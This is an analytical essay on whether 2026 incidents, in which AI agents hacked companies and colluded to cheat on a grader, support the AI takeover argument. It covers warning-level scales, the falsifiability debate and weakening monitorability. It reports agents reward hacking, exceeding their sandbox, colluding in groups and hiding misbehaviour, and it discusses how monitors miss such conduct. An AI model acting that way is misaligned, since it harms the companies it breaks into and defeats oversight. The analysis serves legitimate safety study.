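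Whether a mild first attack is evidence of safety depends on how likely it would be if the danger were real. Suppose that 30% of AI attacks do serious damage in a dangerous world and 1% do in a safer world. An attack then has a 70% chance of being mild in the dangerous world and a 99% chance in the safer one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.71. Someone who was 40% sure of being in the dangerous world should lower that to 32% after one mild attack and to about 2% after ten.

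Now suppose the danger grows with capability, so that today's agents would do serious damage in only 3% of attacks even in the dangerous world. Observing one mild attack then lowers the probability of the dangerous world from 40% to 39.5%, and observing ten lowers it to 35%. The evidence is weak because mild attacks are now likely in both worlds. Mild attacks by much more capable agents would be stronger evidence.

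The incidents were mild because the agents were looking for information about a grader and had no use for wrecking servers. If they had tried to do serious damage and failed, that would be some evidence that defences hold. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that nobody knows what a similar swarm would do to a bank, a hospital or a government agency. An agent that breaks into a hospital's systems to look for a file could do serious harm without intending to.

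Alexander's comparisons are persuasive about hacking, since people know that hacking can do great damage and that AI keeps getting better at it. They are much less persuasive about takeover. Doctors know that untreated cancer tends to grow because they have followed many patients, and forecasters have tracked many hurricanes from edge to centre. Nobody has watched an AI incident grow into a takeover, and the escalation premise is the claim that one would. Anyone who already accepts that premise will find the hurricane a good comparison, but it gives a sceptic no reason to accept the premise.

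### Negligence and the word "rogue"

Other commentators see the attack mainly as a case of corporate carelessness. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that millions of software developers use agents with few problems, and that OpenAI made its agents dangerous by removing restrictions and containing them poorly. He compares OpenAI's test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a prize. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

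He is right about the negligence, since OpenAI ignored several warnings. But negligence doesn't explain why the agents looked for a way out, and blaming it is reassuring only if companies will stop being negligent. Anthropic's agents got online because an outside testing company had misconfigured its system, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which exists to make AI safer, didn't watch its own tests as they ran. The route to takeover that Cotra describes depends on companies making such mistakes.

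Newport also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic don't know how to build a superintelligence and are many innovations away from one, which would block the later steps of her route. A reader replied that leading models had gone within the year from under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning, to solving it. Solving a test doesn't show that a model could run a company, but progress that fast makes it risky to assume the needed capabilities will stay out of reach. The early steps don't need a superintelligence, since ordinary agents took the first one in July.

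Kapoor and Narayanan, who are known for arguing that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, take a middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They agree that the incidents call for urgent action, but they see them primarily as a security problem and reject the assumption that losing control of an agent is inherently catastrophic. In their view, people should identify specific dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and military AI, and defend against each. They also think that extra money would do more good spent on controlling agents than on aligning them, and that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

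They count the incidents as support for their view that dangerous behaviour will emerge gradually. The behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. Cotra also sees the agents as clumsy but fears that the next group will be better at hiding. Both readings fit the July incidents, since we would expect clumsy agents both early in a gradual process and just before agents learn to hide.

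How incidents come to light is more informative. Hugging Face detected its own intruders, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view. But neither of the first two companies that Anthropic contacted about its models' break-ins had noticed anything, and the public learned about OpenAI's agents on the German wiki months later. Anyone who is optimistic because warnings will be gradual has to assume that people will notice them in time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models.

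*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), by Glyn Moody on the technology site Techdirt, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides more important issues. The word does mislead in one way, because it suggests that the agents turned against the people they worked for. They were pursuing their assigned tasks, but by means that their instructions ruled out.

Cotra and Patel defend talk of AI agents' goals and intentions on practical grounds. Cotra uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which holds that it makes sense to describe a system as wanting things if doing so helps predict what it will do. People talk about what a company wants in the same way. She adds that we should not assume agents want what humans want, just as we should not assume ants do. Few people would commit a crime to pass an unimportant exam, so a reader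 who imagined a human in the agents' place would probably not have predicted the attack.

The takeover argument depends little on this dispute. A company has lost control of programs on its computers if it can't find them or shut them down, whether or not the programs want anything.

### A scale of warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a scale for this kind of risk. Its paper, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks and lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goals that fail to carry over from training to new situations, and gradual change in behaviour.

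| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, two or more indicators in the same system, or indicators that become more frequent or sophisticated |
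| 4 | Widespread incidents in ordinary use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrective measures don't work, and there is harm at scale |

The report came out in February, before the break-ins, and doesn't assign a current level. Level 2 is a defensible grade for 2026 if one counts only isolated incidents in ordinary use and treats the break-ins as accidents during tests. But the user reports collected in Britain show similar behaviour across many products, which points to Level 3. The attack on Hugging Face also combined unauthorised resources, deception and concealment, which are all conditions for Level 4. The report's wording leaves unclear whether Level 4 requires all of its first group of conditions or only some, so careful readers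 could grade the summer's incidents differently.

Level 5 is easier to rule out. Hugging Face rebuilt its cluster, OpenAI closed the accounts that agents had taken over, and neither company has reported that the measures failed. The paper also describes a threshold above which nobody can restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures. Wiping a cluster is mildly destructive, but companies often do it after an ordinary intrusion, so it is a weak reason to say that the Hugging Face incident crossed that threshold.

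The scale mostly grades how common, varied and harmful misbehaviour has become. It is therefore a poor measure of how close AI is to a takeover by Cotra's route, where the decisive event could be a single deployment that nobody sees. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies moved quickly to contain AI agents after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. If she is right, the grade could stay low because people are missing evidence that would raise it.

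### From present agents to future ones

Any forecast based on the summer's incidents has to assume something about how future systems will resemble current ones. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) argues that some language models and game-playing agents were already misaligned, and that these cases suggest misalignment is the default result of machine learning, whatever the design of the system. More capable systems could do more harm if misaligned, and Dung expects them to be harder to align as well.

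The claim about harm is more likely to be right than the claim about difficulty. The July incidents support it, because agents with weaker hacking skills would have stayed in their sandboxes. The evidence on difficulty is mixed. In Anthropic's simulation of the break-ins, Mythos 5's successor did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5, so at least one developer improved its models' behaviour between versions.

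Dung also holds that misalignment tends to make a system less useful, which would give companies a commercial reason to fix it. But Anthropic released the less aligned of two versions of Mythos 5, the one its employees found more usable.

Even if Dung is right on every point, this shows only that future systems will be more dangerous and harder to align, which isn't enough to establish the escalation premise. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will become powerful and asks what else would have to be true for humans to lose power. Two of his conditions, mentioned in the first section, are that the systems have broad goals and that force serves them better than trade.

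A third condition is that AI systems' abilities fall in a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, where they have most reason to dominate people. A weak system can't gain control over people, and a very strong one might not need to, because it would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human interference. It could still harm people by changing the world around them. If AI improves gradually, it will probably pass through the Goldilocks zone, but Bales allows that the zone may not exist.

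The July agents seem to have been below that level. They could break into companies, but they depended on OpenAI for their computing power and stopped when something ended their runs.

Bales also argues that if control of civilisation were easy enough to seize, even systems with narrow goals might form a coalition to seize it and use it to achieve each member's goals. This point looks more important since July, though Bales says it relies on strong assumptions about how powerful the systems are and how well they coordinate.

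In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents with separate tasks worked together, which is decent evidence for the assumption about coordination. The attack provides almost no evidence that it would be easy to seize control of anything as large as a government.

Cotra needs something similar for her own route, because a group that forms to cheat on a hacking test has no obvious reason to want lasting power. She suggests that its aims would change over time, because hidden groups that spread and protected themselves would outlast the others, whatever they had first set out to do. This argument from selection is reasonable, and it explains how broad goals could grow out of narrow ones. But the July agents worked together for less than a week, which is too short to show whether this happens.

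### What people did about it

The response began before anyone outside OpenAI knew how large the attack had been. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its role, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to 80,000 Hours. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

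The letter committed nobody to anything, but it addressed a real obstacle to slowing down. Many people at these companies say they would slow down if their rivals did, and believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing. A public letter lets each company see that staff at the others feel the same way, though it provides no information about what Chinese companies would do.

The letter encouraged Daniel Kokotajlo. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sort the ways the world might prepare for superintelligence into several plans, from muddling through to an international agreement to slow down, and estimate each plan's chance of a good outcome. According to Astral Codex Ten's reading of Kokotajlo's comments, the letter made the better plans more likely, which raised his estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a single-digit number of percentage points.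 For example, if 10 points of probability move from a plan with a 40% chance of survival to one with an 80% chance, the overall chance rises by 4 points.

His estimate is a rare case in which the response effect can be separated from what an incident reveals. Someone who already expected agents to misbehave learned little from the attack itself, but could become more hopeful because other people took it seriously. The attack can't explain all of the response, though, since the organisers had probably begun work on the letter before OpenAI's disclosure.

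In August, 30 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, and Greg Casar, who led the group, called the reply insufficient. In September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI a week later. More than 100 companies signed a call for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, but it contained no binding commitments.

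Some responses could make things worse. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the attack had created pressure to stop testing models for hacking skills, which would leave people not knowing what the models can do. People in Washington have asked her why companies don't just punish a model that misbehaves, but she thinks punishing models for failing impossible tasks helped cause the attack. She also regrets that OpenAI locked the main model away, because researchers could have learned a lot from it. And if companies retire the models whose misconduct they can read about and keep the others, they may select for models that hide it.

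The companies have also slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though he said no incident had prompted the delay. In December, the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

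A six-week delay can slow overall progress so little because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors carry on as before. In the summer, Alexander guessed that removing any one company from the race entirely would slow progress by less than 10%, which leads to a similar figure, since 10% of six weeks is about four days. A pause by all the leading companies at once could slow progress far more, but it would require the kind of coordination that the letter asked governments to support.

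## Whether any observation could count against the takeover argument

Asking people what would change their minds is one way to find out whether they are reasoning from evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the best-known believers in an AI takeover have no answer. They wrote eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. They run Mechanize, a startup that sells AI companies practice tasks for training agents, so a halt to AI development could put them out of business.

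Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development. Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim than Carlsmith, who gave escalation a 40% chance if the earlier premises hold. They think that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. An objection to their confidence may therefore not affect Carlsmith's estimate.

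### The charge, step by step

The book's central thesis is about training. Companies train AI models by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a model a little at a time to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares think the resulting preferences will have no simple relation to what the developers wanted, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object as follows:

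1. The thesis concerns the results of current training methods, so it should lead to predictions about models that companies have already trained. If it leads only to predictions about future superintelligences, nobody can test it in time.
2. The book contains almost no such predictions. Its main chapter on misalignment has an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI company, but hardly any research on real models.
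3. An online appendix lists six kinds of real misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and the episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. But humans also blackmail people and admire Hitler, so human drives explain these cases better. The cases are also rare.
4. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.
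5. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this good behaviour because developers trained the models to seem friendly. By that reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.
6. Developers can fix problems as they appear, as engineers did with cars and planes. There will be a long period in which AI is about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world.

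Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book is closer to theology than to science. Danaher had made a milder version of this comparison ten years earlier.

The critics agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence. They never list what they would accept, but their objections imply that it would include a theory of training that correctly predicted how present models behave, specific evidence that models hide malicious motives, or models with motives that no human has. They already accept that reward hacking and sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its users, are real risks.

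The demand for evidence of inhuman motives is hard to meet. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and humans have done nearly every bad thing that can be done with words or computers. People break into companies, invent false identities and recruit volunteers. The theory that AI has human drives is therefore about as hard to refute as the theory that it has alien ones.

A bug in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 is a better candidate for an alien drive. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model silently opened a calculator and added 1+1 during about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had rewarded using the calculator. No human has an urge like that, but it isn't dangerous, which suggests that strangeness is the wrong thing to look for.

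S.K., who published a point-by-point reply to the essay, argues that if AI systems have human drives, aligning them might be no easier than stopping Germans from supporting the Nazis would have been. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay thought a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous. Whether a system could gain power over everyone matters more to the takeover argument than whether its motives are alien.

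The essay's best technical argument is that training a model differs from evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in a model. Barnett and colleagues therefore think that training is more like raising a child in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest, and where the child will very probably come to condemn it too. Another commenter replied that developers write a fairly simple scoring rule and a procedure for updating the model, rather than choosing each number, and that those instructions would easily fit into DNA.

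The July attack gives some support to each side. OpenAI had rewarded persistence, teamwork and, by accident, shortcuts, and its agents showed all three. Barnett and colleagues would expect agents to behave as they were trained to, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect that behavior to differ from what OpenAI wanted. The attack is evidence about the difficulty of alignment, but not much about escalation.

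### Replies to the charge

Defenders of the takeover argument can reply that no one-off event can be tested in the way the critics seem to want, because nobody can watch humanity lose control several times and count how often it happens. People can still test parts of the argument, such as whether training produces agents that break rules to succeed, or whether such agents gain access to other people's computers. Several of Carlsmith's premises can be tested this way, and the 2026 incidents tested two of them.

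One commenter on the essay went further and said that if an argument shows logically that a future system would be dangerous, it is silly to object that there is no empirical evidence. The commenter is right about the logic, but a valid argument establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true. The premises here include claims about what training does to a model, which people can check only by observation.

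Another dispute is whether someone can predict the end of a process without predicting the middle. A beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of its moves. But the beginner's confidence comes from a record of many games, and nobody has such a record for superintelligence. An astronomer who predicts that a comet will hit the Earth can use the same calculation to predict where a telescope will find it next month. If Yudkowsky and Soares understand AI well enough to be nearly certain about the outcome, it is fair to expect them to make more predictions about the years before it.

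A second reply is that the claim that no takeover will occur is just as hard to refute early. If two people expect the same observations for the next five years, those observations can't settle their disagreement. Both views are then open to the charge of unfalsifiability, and the dispute is about their starting assumptions. The sceptic can point out that earlier technologies became safer with experience, and the believer can answer that no earlier technology made its own plans.

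The two claims differ in how they could fail, though. Carlsmith's argument has a deadline, so reaching 2070 without a takeover would count against it. The claim in the book's title is conditional. Only a superintelligence that left people alive could refute it, and the book calls for a ban on building one. The claim could still be true, in which case the ban would be sensible, but support for it has to come from its parts.

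The fourth objection is based on the lack of murderous plots. S.K. replies that no current model could take over or survive without humans. A model that understood this would have no reason to try. If so, both sides should expect no plots, and their absence is little evidence for either. The objection will become stronger as models become more capable, provided people can still tell whether the models are plotting.

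The remaining reply is that the argument did yield predictions. Some people credit MIRI with foreseeing how current models cheat. A commenter on the essay disputes this, because researchers had recorded reward hacking before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving towards a goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot that earned reward for staying on a track learned to drive back and forth along one straight section.

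A correct prediction supports a theory about takeover only if the theory's critics rejected that prediction at the time. These examples show that predicting reward hacking isn't enough, because anyone who had read the earlier research could have done it.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares expected

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page the book's authors wrote in August 2025 for the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, begins with the answer "Maybe". They are much firmer about the most dangerous systems: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down, so any disaster that could serve as a warning would come from a much less capable AI.

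They doubt that people would draw the right conclusion from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the real danger is the wrong people having AI, and that they need to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, companies might say that the AI was too stupid to notice and that the solution is a smarter one.

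Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID. Researchers still argue about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a small chance of a leak should have ended research that makes viruses more dangerous, but most of it continued. They contrast this with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, and six of the seven later Apollo missions meant to land on the Moon did so. AI developers can't trace a model's misbehaviour to a specific fault in this way, so they would learn less from a warning.

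They also allow for the opposite outcome, in which politicians use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, provided they have prepared for it. The United States did something similar after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse.

Barnett and colleagues' charge is strongest on warning shots. Yudkowsky and Soares say that warning shots may or may not come, and that people may ignore them, respond badly or respond harshly. Hardly any sequence of events would contradict this. They may just be stating their uncertainty, but then they can't count whatever happens as a success for their theory.

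Their use of evidence from current models is easier to defend. They treat bad behaviour as a sign of alien drives but friendliness as weak evidence of good ones. This asymmetry can be reasonable, since developers train models to be friendly, so misbehaviour that survives this training is more surprising. However, by the rule Yudkowsky himself illustrated with the witch trials, anyone who becomes more worried when a model blackmails someone in a test has to become less worried when it doesn't.

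### Checking the record

Both sides made some predictions before July 2026 that are specific enough to check, including several discussed earlier. Another comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025. At the time, some people thought that language models had made the old fears obsolete, because the models only predicted text and would behave well if told to imitate a nice person. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2027* argued that this was temporary because companies wanted agents and would train models on coding, hacking and games, which would give the models goals based on succeeding at tasks.

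| Date | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom, on one reading: early accidents will come from errors of judgement, not from systems that knowingly break rules | Wrong so far |
| By 2017 | Goertzel: an AI with bad goals will do something visibly bad before it learns to hide them | Fits July, but nobody can count any that hid successfully |
| 2020 | Hubinger: copies of a model could coordinate against people | Partly right. Hundreds did, clumsily and for less than a week |
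| 2021 | Carlsmith: weaker systems will probably misbehave first, while people can still correct them | Right |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: training agents will give them goals based on success at tasks | Right about narrow goals, untested for ambitious ones |
| August 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares: the next, slightly more serious escape attempts won't be news | Wrong |
| August 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares: there may be clearer warning signs | Too vague to score |
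| November 2025 | Barnett and colleagues: the most plausible risks have precedents, such as reward hacking | Right about the kind of risk, but they gave no scale |
| November 2025 | Barnett and colleagues: people will be able to observe problems and correct them | Mixed |
| June 2026 | OpenAI staff: there is no need to stop the ExploitGym run | Wrong |
| Various | Critics: language models only imitate people and have no goals | Wrong if it meant that they wouldn't break rules to succeed; otherwise too vague |

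People worried about a takeover were most clearly wrong about how the public would react to warning signs. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that people had met earlier signs with a "collective shrug" and would do so again. Instead, the attack became a major story. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) called OpenAI's disclosure "terrifying". According to Astral Codex Ten, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the attack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally".

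They were closer to right about OpenAI, where staff saw early signs and let the tests continue. Interest in Washington was also limited. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that when reporters asked Altman whether the attack had come up in his meetings with lawmakers, he said "not really".

It is too early to say whether the response will be good enough. An incident is more likely to change policy if it surprises people, if they blame AI for it, and if they then want slower development rather than more AI for defence. The July attack surprised many people, and they blamed AI for it. The evidence on whether they want slower development is mixed. Members of Congress proposed a law that would require companies to be able to turn off their AI systems quickly, but Hugging Face's chief executive asked for $100 million, partly to build defences out of AI models. Soares thought the employees'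 letter about slowing development did too little and came too late.

The critics' prediction about precedents was good. The July agents were trying to cheat on a test, and a reader who took reward hacking seriously was better prepared for this than one who expected a malicious AI. But Barnett and colleagues offered reward hacking as a more modest alternative to the fears in the book, and did not suggest that it might involve 700 agents breaking into another company. Someone who expected a takeover to begin with ordinary cheating could claim the same success.

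Companies did both better and worse than their prediction about correcting problems implies. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in simulated break-ins much less often than Mythos 5, but OpenAI observed the problem for two months without correcting it. Iteration corrects a fault only if the people who see it recognise it as a fault and have a reason to stop.

Predictions of harmless behaviour were the least accurate, and some of the people who made them had the best information. OpenAI's staff were looking at the agents' activity when they advised against stopping the run. In late July, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack, the UK AI Security Institute made a similar mistake by assuming that its agents didn't need to be told to leave outsiders alone. But nobody has caught an AI system plotting to kill everyone, so the broadest prediction of harmlessness has not been contradicted.

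Numerical forecasts are easier to compare. In *Conditional Trees*, the experts gave a 66% chance that a leading company's AI would behave deceptively by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 32%. If a judge decides that this has happened, the likelihood ratio will be about 2 in favour of the experts' picture of how AI develops, although someone who is right about deception can still be wrong about extinction.

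Anyone who assembles such a record after the event chooses which sentences count as predictions, so the number of correct predictions on each side means little. Their subjects are more informative. The correct predictions were about misbehaviour, cheating and cooperation among agents. None was about a group of agents outlasting people's efforts to remove it, which the escalation premise requires. The record therefore supports the earlier premises more than it supports escalation.

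### Observations that would change the estimate

Neither side has published a list of observations that would count for or against the escalation premise, but the incidents provide possible examples. Each row of this table describes a situation whose outcome could either support or weaken the premise.

| Situation | Would lower the escalation premise | Would raise it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agents have a private way to communicate | For years, they do not collude | They regularly form groups that break rules | Many agents can do what one can't |
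| Agents finish a task and still have access they were not meant to have | They stop or report it | They keep the access or seek more | This separates narrow goals from broad ones |
| Operators begin to shut agents down | The agents stop and leave nothing running | Some copy themselves, hide or come back | A takeover has to survive people's response |
| Testers secretly plant a rogue deployment in a company | Staff find it within days | It stays hidden for months | Cotra's path depends on agents that nobody notices |
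| Developers fix a fault in one setting | The fix also works in unfamiliar settings, and with stronger models | The fault returns where developers did not look | This shows whether corrections keep up with capability |

The first row already has one bad result, because more than 90% of the agents in METR's sample from the OpenAI message board quickly joined in. Years of better behaviour by more capable agents would be good evidence that what happened in July reflected one company's training methods, especially if the agents faced impossible tasks like those on ExploitGym.

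A few refusals to collude would not be enough to count against the takeover argument. If 300 independent tests showed no collusion, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1% per test, with 95% confidence. A 1% rate would still mean about 10,000 cases for a company that ran a million similar tasks. The tests would also have to look real to the agents.

The July attack provides little evidence on the second row, because so many of the agents had impossible tasks. Testers could repeat the situation with hard but solvable tasks and see what agents do with stolen credentials once the agents have passed.

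The last row could settle part of Barnett and colleagues' disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies retrain a model until it misbehaves only in fringe cases. Barnett and colleagues say that this patching has made each generation more controllable. The fall in misbehaviour from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is compatible with both accounts. If independent testers invented new situations after each release, and the rate of severe misbehaviour in them kept falling while capabilities rose, Barnett and colleagues' account would look much more plausible.

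No single observation would come close to proving that a takeover can't happen. After any good result, someone who accepts the takeover argument could say that a later system will be different. That reply is legitimate once, but someone who gives it after every result is no longer treating the results as evidence.

### What quiet would show if models become harder to monitor

In most of the reassuring outcomes in the table, people see no sign of trouble, which is informative only if they would probably have noticed trouble had there been any. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

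The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose that a company's agents either collude every year or never do, and that there are no false alarms. A year without reports is certain if the agents don't collude. If they do, it happens only when nobody finds out:

likelihood ratio of a quiet year = 1 − chance that the public would hear about collusion

The public hears about collusion only if the company detects and discloses it. If each step has a 50% chance, the public hears about it 25% of the time, and a quiet year has a ratio of 0.75. The table shows how this affects someone who starts out 40% sure that the agents collude and someone who starts out 95% sure.

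| Chance that the public would hear in a given year | A 40% estimate after one quiet year | Quiet years needed to bring 95% below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 2 |
| 25% | 33% | 11 |
| 5% | 39% | 58 |

Two years without reported incidents would be enough to change the mind of someone confident in the takeover argument, if monitoring was good and companies were honest. But with poor monitoring, that person could ignore decades without reported incidents and make no mistake in reasoning. The argument would then be close to unfalsifiable in practice, because people could no longer check whether incidents were happening.

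Better monitoring would help here, unlike in the earlier example with two routes to takeover, because the agents are doing something that a good enough monitor could find.

Disclosure matters as much as detection in this calculation, and companies have more control over it. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did about the July attack, and the company kept the wiki incident to itself for months. According to Astral Codex Ten, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would make AI developers report critical incidents and undergo audits. If companies obeyed such a law, a year without reports would be better evidence of safety, which gives sceptics of AI takeover their own reason to support the bill.

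An outsider who saw only the number of known incidents might also mistake worse monitoring for better alignment. If the chance of detection fell from 90% to 30% while the agents behaved as before, that number would fall by two thirds. Cotra has already warned on Planned Obsolescence that the July attack might be the last warning shot, so if no comparable incident follows, she and the sceptics will both be able to explain why.

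To tell these explanations apart, a company would have to measure its chance of detecting collusion. It could instruct some agents to collude in secret, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many its monitors catch. A year with no detected collusion would be good evidence against collusion if the monitors caught 90 out of 100, but much weaker evidence if they caught 30. The test would probably overestimate the chance of detection, because agents told to collude may hide it less skilfully than agents that collude for their own reasons.
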